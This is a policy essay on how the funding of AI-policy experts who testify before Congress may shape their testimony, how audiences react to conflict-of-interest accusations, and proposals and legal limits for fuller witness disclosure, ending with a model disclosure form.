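In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to become a more ordinary company, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the plan or the company. It suspected that Musk was funding or coordinating them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said that OpenAI had also asked for a list of the congressional offices his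 group had spoken to.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoena to Encode by saying that the group had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. The filing was a fair reason to ask whether Musk had paid for the brief but a poor reason to ask about a state bill, and Encode said it had no money from Musk. Asking about Musk's funding was more reasonable for the Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed and had received money from his foundation. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's conduct. The subpoenas went to advocacy groups and their staff and contained no accusation that any academic witness had testified for pay. Still, a small group might hesitate to talk to congressional staff if a company can demand a list of the conversations.

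The most recent letter, sent on 21 July 2026, concerns China. In it, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House members asked the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American policy on AI and data centres. They relied mainly on two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, along with an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations and Fox News articles. The only funder they named was Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who supports socialist organisations. They did not mention effective altruism, Anthropic or Open Philanthropy, and they accused no academic witness.

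Gooden and his colleagues wrote that participants in policy debates should not have "undisclosed financial relationships with our nation's adversaries", but did not discuss who funds the Bitcoin Policy Institute. They asked the Justice Department to check whether groups were obeying disclosure laws and to share its findings with Congress. According to a news report they cited, the department had already opened a grand jury investigation in June into Singham's funding. One signatory, Nathaniel Moran, was not hostile to AI safety rules, and two days later he joined Lieu in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act.

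## Whether funding shapes testimony and whether accusations change minds

Critics of AI experts can usually show that money reached a witness or the witness's employer, but it is harder to show what effect the money had. A funder may support people who already hold a view, so that the view is heard more widely without anyone changing their mind (a selection effect). Funding may also change what a recipient believes, studies or says (an influence effect). The two look alike from outside because in both cases the experts agree with their funder.

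### Telling selection from influence

The simplest test is to compare dates. An expert like Stuart Russell, who held his view before the grant, can't have got it from the grant. But money can also keep a view in place, which the dates can't rule out. Suppose a researcher has warned of disaster for ten years and begins to have doubts, while her funder supports only people who share the worry. She may keep the doubts to herself or stop looking for reasons to doubt, and her public record would still look consistent.

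A change of view soon after a grant is better evidence of influence, though still weak. Many people changed their minds about AI after the release of ChatGPT, with or without funding. Testing for influence would require comparing the recipient with similar researchers who got no money, ideally applicants who narrowly missed the same grant. If the two groups' views diverged after the award, the funder's choice of recipients could hardly explain it. Only the funders know whom they turned down, and apparently none has published such a comparison for AI policy research.

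Researchers could also compare what the AI Now Institute wrote about Microsoft and Google before and after it gave up corporate funding in mid-2022. A harsher tone afterwards would suggest that the money had restrained the institute, unless it gave up the money because it already meant to be harsher.

Jeff Alstott and Dewey Murdick, grantees of the same funder, disagreed over chatbots and pandemics. Such disagreement among grantees rules out the crudest kind of influence. A funder can still influence which subjects people study, as Nancy Connell complained. This is very hard to detect in testimony, because everything the witness says may be honest and well supported, and nobody hears about the subjects that went unstudied.

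### Evidence from medicine and economics

Medical researchers have studied the effects of funding far more than anyone has in AI. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). They were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality. Standard checks for bad methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often.

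These figures mix selection with influence, since a company may mainly fund trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated the two by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It did so in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

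Most of that gap arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and it shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005. Companies also tested better drugs and compared them with weaker rivals, so a simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials exaggerates the sponsor's influence. In this case, a large effect remained after allowing for that selection.

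Funding seems to matter most where researchers have the most freedom. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, pooled medical reviews from 1998 to 2023. Among observational studies, which leave many choices to the researcher, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry sponsorship. The difference was much smaller among randomised trials. Testimony to Congress has no protocol, so on this evidence it might be more vulnerable to funders' influence than a drug trial.

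Clinical guidelines may be the closest medical parallel to testimony, since experts use them to turn evidence into recommendations, but the effect of conflicts of interest on those recommendations is uncertain. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review that found favourable recommendations 1.26 times as likely where there were conflicts of interest. The confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so conflicts may have no effect or may even make favourable recommendations slightly less likely.

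*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal research on cholesterol drugs, provides a counterexample, since the independent studies reported larger benefits. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored papers favoured the drug in their conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Here too, the conclusions were more favourable than the results. Members of Congress hear mostly conclusions, so a member worried about funding would do well to ask for the results behind them.

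How much of this applies to AI depends partly on the funder. The closest match to a drug company testing a product it sells is an expert like Yann LeCun, who advised senators on rules for his employer's products. Open Philanthropy sells nothing, so economics offers a better parallel for its grantees. Barrios and colleagues cite a study in which papers by authors affiliated with central banks reported larger benefits from the banks' bond-buying. Those authors presumably didn't profit from the policy, but they worked for the institution that had adopted it.

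Publication bias doesn't require a profit motive. An institute that fears catastrophe might be slow to publish a study that found little danger, just as a trade association might be slow to publish one that found a lot. Medicine has trial registries that let outsiders count the trials whose results were never published. AI policy research apparently has nothing similar.

Studies of think tanks in Congress mostly describe disclosure and do not measure effects. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that of 237 think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under 30% represented institutions that fully disclose their donors. Outsiders cannot properly test whether funding shaped the testimony of the rest.

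### How much to discount a warning

Some invented numbers help show how much a suspicion of selection should matter. A senator thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not. An independent expert would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. The probability that the danger is real and the expert warns is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the expert warns, the senator should put the probability that the danger is real at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%.

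Now suppose there is an even chance that someone chose this witness because he would warn regardless. The probability of hearing a warning rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 if the danger is real, and to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it isn't. The same warning now raises the senator's estimate that the danger is real only to 0.90 / 1.55, or about 58%.

The same kind of discount applies to experts chosen to reassure. With these numbers, an independent expert has a 0.2 probability of reassuring if the danger is real and 0.7 if it is not.

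| Chance that the witness was chosen to say it regardless | Belief in the danger after a warning | Belief in the danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 22% |
| 25% | 64% | 34% |
| 50% | 58% | 41% |
| 75% | 54% | 46% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even if the senator is certain that a funder picked the witness to give a warning, her estimate only returns to 50% and goes no lower. A critic is therefore wrong to conclude that the danger is imaginary because of who pays an expert, or that disaster is likely because a reassuring expert earns a company salary.

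A witness who would "warn regardless" may still be honest. In a group of 20 honest experts, each would still have a 0.3 chance of warning if there were no real danger. About six would warn, so a funder or committee that wanted a worried expert would almost certainly find one. That expert may be sincere and very able, but the senator learns almost nothing from the fact that one was found. She would learn much more from how many of the 20 are worried, which should be about 16 if the danger is real.

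A listener who hears only the warning should discount it equally whether the money changed the witness's mind or went to someone who already held that view, though the distinction matters a great deal to the witness's reputation.

A witness who disappoints the supposed sponsor deserves no discount on this model. If the senator suspects that someone chose a witness to warn, and the witness reassures her instead, he must be one of the independent ones, and her belief falls all the way to 22%. Murdick's doubts about chatbots and pandemics were testimony of this kind. (Real funders choose less perfectly than the model assumes, so the true figure would be a little higher.)

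Shared funding matters more when several witnesses agree. Warnings from two independent experts would raise the senator's estimate to 88%. If there is an even chance that one funder picked both experts to warn, her estimate should rise only to 60%, and the second warning adds about two points instead of 15. A committee would therefore want to know that Max Tegmark's institute supported Russell's centre, and whether two think tanks that oppose regulation share corporate donors.

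These are all reasons to give less weight to the mere fact that an expert gave a warning, but they do not refute his arguments. If he presents a test in which an AI model helped novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, the committee can have other scientists repeat it. If they get the same result, it no longer matters why he was invited. Selection can still bias the evidence if he presents only the tests that support his case, but an opposing witness can present the others.

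### How audiences react to an accusation

People do not do these calculations, and experiments suggest that a charge of conflict of interest affects them strongly. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students scientific claims from named researchers, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. The students rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale. A second experiment repeated this with 199 adults from 39 states.

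The table gives the drop in support as Cohen's *d*, the change divided by the spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The researcher was a paid consultant to the maker, or had a similar conflict | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The researcher fabricated data in this work | 0.51 | 0.50 |
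| The researcher fabricated data in earlier work | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The researcher's degree came from a weak university | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Colleagues consider the researcher sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Criticism of the data did no more damage than an attack on motives, contrary to what Barnes and colleagues had predicted. The first four kinds of attack did not differ significantly from one another in either group, so the higher figure among adults for conflicts of interest doesn't prove that accusations work better than criticism. But it is striking that they worked about as well, because a missing control group can make a study nearly worthless, while a consulting contract is only a reason to look harder at the study.

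The experiment probably overstates the effect an accusation would have in a hearing. The claims were invented or unfamiliar, so readers had no opinions to defend, and nobody answered the attack. The conflict of interest was also typically a personal payment, a more serious charge than a grant to a witness's employer. The second experiment is a useful replication, but the same team ran it.

The survey by Barrios and colleagues covers more kinds of conflict. They asked academic economists and 1,500 American adults how much they believed a finding, then disclosed a conflict and asked how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%. A research grant from a trading company lowered trust in a study of trading strategies by 34%, and a consulting fee by 40%. An author's party membership and political donations lowered trust by 17%. The researchers chose how to convert answers into percentages,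 counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%, so the comparisons are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

The amount of money made little difference. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and one of $1 million reduced it by 44%. If lawmakers react the same way, an accuser gains almost as much from pointing to a small payment as to a large one. That would reward critics who trace funding through many steps to find even a small link.

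Control over the data affected trust more than funding did. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the company had given up that right. Research that depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models raises the same worry, even when no company pays for it.

Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialty. When the trading study's author had taken $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 36% among economists who study industries and competition, but by only 15% among financial economists. The competition economists were more forgiving of a paper about supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness. AI safety researchers may well be similarly forgiving of philanthropic grants, and computer scientists of company grants.

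A less prominent mention of a conflict may have much less effect. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, wrote short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. In half of the articles, the second scientist had a stake in the claim, such as a job at a maker of weight-loss pills. The 105 students in the first experiment believed the original claim more when its critic had a stake. In two replications, with 110 people online and 105 from the general Australian public, readers largely ignored the critic's stake. All three groups noticed whether the critic worked in a relevant field.

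The results may differ from those of the foot-powder experiment because the Australian articles only mentioned an affiliation and left readers to draw the conclusion. Listing a company beside a witness's name may therefore have little effect, even when a hostile article about the same tie would have a large one.

### Whether disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, who were either estimators or advisers in a task that involved guessing the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew the range of possible values, and gave the estimator a written suggestion.

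Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of the estimators they advised learned of this conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average. The figures below come from Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
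| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated by an extra $4 once the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators departed from the advice by about $2.50 more, but this increase was not statistically significant and was too small to offset the added exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it, or because they feel free to mislead someone who has had fair warning.

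Participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their estimates nearer the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. A second study avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time the estimators discounted conflicted advice significantly, but disclosure again made the advice worse.

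Later experiments, reviewed in Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), gave mixed results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and listeners learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when the adviser's profession had a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Cain was defending his own findings, which counts as a conflict of interest by the standards of the economists' survey, but the reply has some merit. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again, this time with reputations, and also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make things worse.

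A congressional hearing has features of both kinds of experiment. Witnesses have reputations, and an opponent may be sitting beside them. But nobody reveals the true probability of an AI catastrophe at the end, so a witness who exaggerates or understates it can always claim to have been sincere. In that respect a hearing is closer to the original jar experiment. However, most academic witnesses don't earn more when a senator becomes more alarmed. No one seems to have tested whether AI experts shade their testimony after disclosing a funder.

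### What happened in Congress

Where the record is clear, members have seldom asked witnesses about funding. No senator raised it with the three witnesses on 8 March 2023. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing that May, Senator John Kennedy asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether he made a lot of money, and Altman answered that he had no equity in the company. Because the question was about personal wealth, a professor could have answered it without disclosing a grant to their laboratory.

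At the House Science Committee that June, the chairman mentioned that Lux Capital had invested in Hugging Face. Hendrix records that Shahin Farshchi of Lux then told members he was worried about the dominance of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The chairman's remark was useful because members could weigh this complaint knowing that Farshchi had invested in smaller AI companies, though the complaint might still be a good one.

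Congressional witnesses' funding went undisclosed and undiscussed long before the AI debate. The Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Hearings and the Culture of Spending* found that almost none of the federally funded witnesses it reviewed disclosed the amount and source of their grants, and that the self-interest in their testimony was "almost never addressed". Heritage campaigns for lower government spending, so it had its own reason to look for this, but the same pattern would be unsurprising at a hearing on AI.

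Nobody appears to have counted the questions about funding at the AI hearings of 2023 to 2026. A count would be feasible, since Ban and colleagues have already classified witnesses at far more hearings. The person counting would also have to judge each question's purpose, because a member who asks about a donor may only be grandstanding.

The more thorough inquiries came by letter. Senator Ted Cruz asked RAND about its funding in September 2024, a year after Alstott had testified and too late for the answer to help the senators who had heard him.

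The charges did not stop RAND from testifying. Its researcher Jim Mitre appeared before a Senate committee six months after Cruz's letter, when Cruz's party controlled the chamber. None of the published accusations includes an example of an academic who lost an invitation because of them. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because staff can drop a name from a list of possible witnesses without leaving a public record. A better test would compare how often RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology testified on AI before and after Politico's articles of October 2023, with unaccused think tanks as a baseline. It would have to account for the change of party control in the Senate in 2025.

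There is even less evidence about whether accusations change opinions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran each signed a critical letter, one about the quality of AI safety research and the other about foreign-linked groups, yet both have worked on AI safety bills. Evidently they could question researchers or advocacy groups and still take the danger seriously. Neither letter was aimed at effective altruism, though, so these examples are weak evidence of how members responded to that charge.

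The experiments give some reason to expect a smaller effect on lawmakers than on students. Barrios and colleagues found that people who already believed a finding strongly lost less trust when they learned of a conflict of interest. In early 2023, many members were still learning about AI and had few firm opinions that might have limited an accusation's effect. By the time the Trump administration attacked effective altruism in September 2026, members had been hearing from experts and companies for more than three years.

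The effect of that campaign would be hard to measure even with good polling. Officials who already opposed regulation had a clear motive to repeat the charges, and listeners who already distrusted the experts were likely to accept them. If a poll found that people who believe the accusations also dismiss the warnings, it would not show whether the accusations persuaded them or they had dismissed the warnings first.

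## Proposals for fuller disclosure and the objections to them

Watchdogs and members of Congress have proposed several ways to make witnesses disclose more about who pays them. Almost all the proposals concern money from foreign governments, but the money at issue in the AI debate comes mostly from American foundations and companies. None of the proposals would make a committee's disclosure forms show Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND.

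### A Senate rule and an end to the exemption

After reviewing House forms, POGO recommended that the Senate adopt the House rule, preferably an improved version, and that witnesses report all their foreign funding, whether or not it relates to the hearing. It also recommended that committees bar witnesses who break the rules from testifying again, and that they require witnesses to disclose their employers' financial ties even when testifying in an individual capacity.

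If the Senate had copied the House rule unchanged, the rule would have added little disclosure to the Senate's AI hearings of September 2023. Jeff Alstott would have had to report RAND's related federal contracts. Yann LeCun would probably have had to list his post at Meta, which he announced without being required to. Ending the individual-capacity exemption would reveal more about the funding of universities and think tanks, but only the kinds of money the rule already covers.

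House committees may already add their own disclosure questions without waiting for the whole chamber to act. Hudiburg notes that committees adopt their rules at the start of each Congress, so one that wanted to know about private grants could start asking in January 2027.

### Representative Banks's resolution

Jim Banks, then a Republican congressman from Indiana, introduced the most detailed proposal on 18 November 2021. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 805* (2021) would have required witnesses to report federal and foreign money that went to their employer, in whatever capacity they testified. It counted money from foreign political parties and state-owned companies as foreign money. Witnesses would also have had to list foreign contracts they had applied for in the past year, and paid work to advance the interests of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. Anyone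 who knowingly and willfully gave a committee false answers would have lost the right to testify before it for three years.

Banks said in Axios' *Targeting foreign cash behind congressional testimony* that "Congress works best when all the cards are face up on the table." Axios also reported that even after the House tightened the disclosure rule that January, several witnesses had avoided it by claiming to testify only for themselves.

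Banks's version would have worked badly at an AI hearing. It dropped the condition that the money relate to the hearing's subject, so a computer scientist would have had to list every federal grant to her university over three years, including the medical school's. At a large university that could mean thousands of entries, and a committee might never find the relevant one.

It would also have removed a useful question. According to the summary in LegiList's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2021), witnesses would have had to disclose positions only at organisations that had taken foreign state money, rather than at any organisation with an interest in the hearing. A professor who advised an American AI start-up without such funding could then have left the post off the form.

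The resolution had 46 cosponsors, none of them Democrats, and died in the Rules Committee. One cosponsor, Greg Steube of Florida, tried again a year later with a statement on Truth in Testimony reform, included in the House Committee on Rules' *Members' Day Hearing on Proposed Rules Changes for the 118th Congress* (2022), but the House did not change the rule.

### Bills on think tanks and other nonprofits

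Other members would put the duty to disclose funding on the organisation instead of the witness. In June 2025, Lance Gooden, who later wrote to the Justice Department about foreign-linked AI groups, introduced the *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to the bill's findings, universities must report foreign gifts to the Department of Education, but think tanks have no such duty. The bill would require charities to disclose gifts of more than $10,000 from foreign governments and political parties, and the Treasury to publish them in a searchable database, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lance Gooden sponsors bill demanding transparency in think tanks funded by China*.

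A weaker bill, the Foreign Funding Transparency Act, has gone further, winning approval from the House Ways and Means Committee on 22 July 2026. It would require nonprofits with at least $200,000 in receipts or $500,000 in assets to report their total contributions from foreign nationals, with separate figures for countries of concern, according to EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026). They would not have to name donors. Every Republican on the committee voted for the bill and every Democrat voted against it, so Independent Sector expects it to face major challenges in the Senate (*House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup*).

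The committee also approved a bill on fiscal sponsors, charities that receive and manage money for projects without their own tax-exempt status. This bill does cover domestic arrangements. A sponsor would have to list each project, the sums involved and the officer in charge, which could help someone trace a small AI policy group to its fiscal sponsor. But the sponsor would not have to name the donors, and the bill exempts donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors give through an intermediary without being named.

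Annual tax returns would also arrive too late for many hearings. A gift a think tank received in January might not appear until well into the following year, after the committee had heard the witness and perhaps voted on the bill.

### Proposals for January 2027

The House adopts new rules at the start of each Congress, and the Rules Committee invited members to suggest changes at a hearing on 2 September 2026 (House Committee on Rules' *Member Day Hearing on Proposed Rules Changes for the 120th Congress* (2026)). Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat from Washington State, asked the committee to allow remote testimony, partly to reduce the influence of lobbyists and paid policy professionals (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez Testifies on Her Bills to Clean Up Congress* (2026)). Her change would affect who testifies, not what they disclose, but it might make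 it easier to find a second expert who disagrees with the first.

A cross-party coalition sent the House four recommendations on 5 November, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges House to Adopt Institutional Reforms in the 120th Congress* (2026). The ethics section covers members' share trading and prediction-market bets but doesn't mention witnesses. The coalition also wants more and better-paid staff, who would presumably be better at spotting a weak argument from any witness.

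Apparently nobody has published a proposal to change the witness rule for the new Congress, and no member seems to have proposed requiring witnesses to name private and corporate funders.

### Donor privacy

The most serious objection to naming private funders is that donors have a constitutional interest in privacy. That interest goes back to 1958, when the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the civil-rights organisation NAACP. The Congressional Research Service (2021) recounts undisputed evidence that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence.

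The U.S. Supreme Court applied that reasoning to donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The justices voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities, including those that had not sued.

Chief Justice John Roberts applied a test called exacting scrutiny. It requires an important government interest, a substantial relation between that interest and the disclosure, and a rule narrowly tailored to the problem, according to *Divided court invalidates California donor disclosure rules* (Howe, 2021). California failed the last requirement. Roberts wrote that the state had cast a "dragnet" over tens of thousands of charities for information that mattered in only a few investigations, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court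 rules California may not force Koch-backed charity* (2021).

Both challengers were conservative groups, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP's Legal Defense Fund supported their case for donor privacy (*Brief Amici Curiae of the American Civil Liberties Union*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Court normally makes challengers prove a burden on their rights before it demands a narrowly drawn law (ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of association, SCOTUS rules*).

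On 29 April 2026 the Court went a little further, this time unanimously. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, explain that the subpoena injured the group as soon as the state issued it, because it would deter donors. The justices decided only that First Choice could sue in federal court, but Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands can deter donors even if only officials see the names, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

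In both recent cases, state officials demanded records from organisations. Disclosure should be easier to defend in a congressional hearing. An invited expert can decline to testify, or send the committee a letter instead. The demand covers only one witness and one subject, and the committee needs the answer immediately to weigh the testimony. The Constitution also lets each chamber set the rules of its own proceedings, and courts seldom interfere.

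These differences don't settle the matter. In 1892 the Supreme Court said that a chamber of Congress may not use its rules to violate fundamental rights. The government is limited in the conditions it can attach to an invitation, and a witness under subpoena has no choice about appearing. The House also posts its forms online, whereas California had promised to keep its donor lists confidential, so a donor named on a witness's form would be more exposed.

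No court appears to have ruled on whether congressional witnesses can be required to disclose their private funders. A rule limited to large funders of the witness's own work would probably survive a legal challenge, especially if private individuals could remain anonymous. A demand for a think tank's whole donor list would be much closer to what California did. Foundations such as Good Ventures, which already publish their grants, would lose almost no privacy under either rule.

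### Paperwork, reluctant witnesses and ammunition for critics

Academics with many grants could reasonably object to Banks's wording, but a question about their own work on the hearing's subject would take little time to answer. Scientists who apply for federal grants already have to list their current and pending support, so they could copy much of the answer from that list. An employer's funding is harder to disclose because an ordinary researcher may not know about it, as Naz Durakoglu's case showed. Employers could solve this by giving every witness the same up-to-date paragraph about their funding.

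Some experts might refuse to testify if they had to disclose more. Nobody seems to have measured this, but most people invited to testify are glad to accept, and the House has added to its disclosure rule three times without any obvious shortage of witnesses. Penalties may deter experts more than disclosure questions do. POGO's proposal to bar violators from testifying again could frighten an honest professor who is unsure whether a grant must be disclosed. Banks's ban was fairer because it applied only to deliberate falsehood.

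Critics would certainly use the forms. Independent Sector argues that the new figures required by the foreign-funding bill would be of little use to the tax authorities but would help anyone who wanted to attack an organisation. The worry is reasonable, since small payments reduced trust in researchers nearly as much as large ones in the survey by Barrios and colleagues. A form that listed every small payment would mainly help accusers, so a sensible rule needs a minimum reporting amount.

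Secrecy would not have protected the experts critics have attacked so far, because reporters found most of the grants in public records. If everyone on a panel had to fill in the same form, a member who attacked one witness's funder could at least compare that funder with the other witnesses' funders. Disclosure can also lead advisers to exaggerate, as happened in the coin-jar experiments, so members would still need to question the advice itself.

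### What journals and think tanks already do

Medical journals ask for much more disclosure than the House does. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors that requires authors to list all support for the paper, as well as other related grants, consulting fees, speaking fees, board posts and shares from the previous 36 months. The editors define "related" to cover any company or nonprofit whose interests the paper might affect, and they advise authors to disclose a tie when in doubt. A witness who used that definition would almost certainly have to list ties to a foundation that campaigns on AI policy.

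However, journal rules depend on authors' honesty, and editors rarely check. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that readers of social media research could not have learned of most company ties. Committee staff would need to compare a congressional form with the witness's curriculum vitae and employer's website.

Think tanks can also disclose more than the rule requires. Brookings witnesses did this by including a statement that linked to its donor lists. Brookings told POGO it had worked out the statement's wording with the House Rules Committee. This is better than disclosing nothing, but a busy congressional aide still has to search a long list for the relevant donors.

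The donor lists report gifts in wide bands. The top band at the Center for Strategic and International Studies was $500,000 and above. On that scale, Open Philanthropy's $55 million for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would have fallen in the same band as a gift one-hundredth its size. A funder's share of the budget would be more informative, because it indicates how much the institution would lose if the funder left.

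### A model disclosure

A form that combined the journals' questions with budget shares could fit on one page:

1. Who has paid for your work on this hearing's subject in the past 36 months? List each grant, contract or gift of $5,000 or more and its amount, including money that reached you through your employer or an intermediary.
2. Do you own shares, options or a right to profits worth $5,000 or more in a company that could gain or lose from the policies under discussion? Name the company and give the approximate value. Leave out broad investment funds.
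3. Which organisations with an interest in the subject have employed you, paid you $5,000 or more, or given you a board or advisory post in the past 36 months? Give the approximate pay, and include any job you have agreed to take.
4. Who supplies 10% or more of your employer's budget? At a university, answer for your centre or laboratory. If you founded or run a company, name each investor who owns 10% or more. If funders from one industry together supply 10%, name the industry and its share. You may list a private individual as anonymous.

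Witnesses in both chambers would answer the form's questions, whatever capacity they testified in, and could add a sentence explaining any answer. The table applies the form to three invented witnesses.

| | Professor at a centre with one main funder | Professor who founded a company | Civil-rights scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for work on the subject | $1.2 million from the foundation | $600,000 from the National Science Foundation | $300,000 from a foundation |
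| Shares | None | 12% of the company, about $48 million | None |
| Posts | Director of the centre, $250,000 a year | Company director, unpaid | Institute fellow, $110,000 a year |
| Largest funders | The foundation, 90% of the centre's budget | Laboratory: National Science Foundation, 70%. Company: a venture firm, 25% | A foundation, 55%; technology companies, 15%; an anonymous individual, 12% |

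The first professor's centre gets $4.5 million of its $5 million annual budget from one foundation. Her university spends $2 billion, so the foundation supplies only about 0.2% of the university's money and would not appear if she had to name only the university's main funders. The form therefore covers the centre's funding. She has no personal stake in the policy beyond her job, but members can see that the centre might close without the foundation. They could then ask whether the foundation has ever renewed a grant after disliking something the centre published. The same disclosure is required whether the foundation fears catastrophe or regulation.

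The words "gain or lose" cover the second professor's shares, because his company could gain if the proposed licensing rules slowed its bigger rivals. He might sincerely think he has nothing to declare, since the rules would apply only to the largest models and his company is too small to be covered. The $48 million is an estimate based on his 12% share of the $400 million at which investors last valued the company, and he may never be able to sell at that price. Even so, an approximate figure shows that his stake is far larger than his salary. The venture firm is also relevant because it may own parts of many AI companies and have its own views on the bill.

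The civil-rights scholar is the easiest to treat unfairly. Three technology companies supply 6%, 5% and 4% of her institute's budget. Each is below the 10% threshold, but she has to report their combined share because they might all oppose the same bill. The Senate's rule on fellows similarly treats an industry as a single funder. If she asks Congress to make those companies liable for discrimination, a critic could quote the 15% without mentioning her position. She should use her extra sentence to state that all three oppose the bill.

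Her anonymous donor may have good reason to fear harassment, as the NAACP's members did. The donor could also be a technology investor who wants to hide an interest in the bill. The committee can't tell which from the form, but it can see that one unnamed person supplies 12% of the budget. It can then ask her whether that person has money in an AI company, and she could answer without naming the donor.
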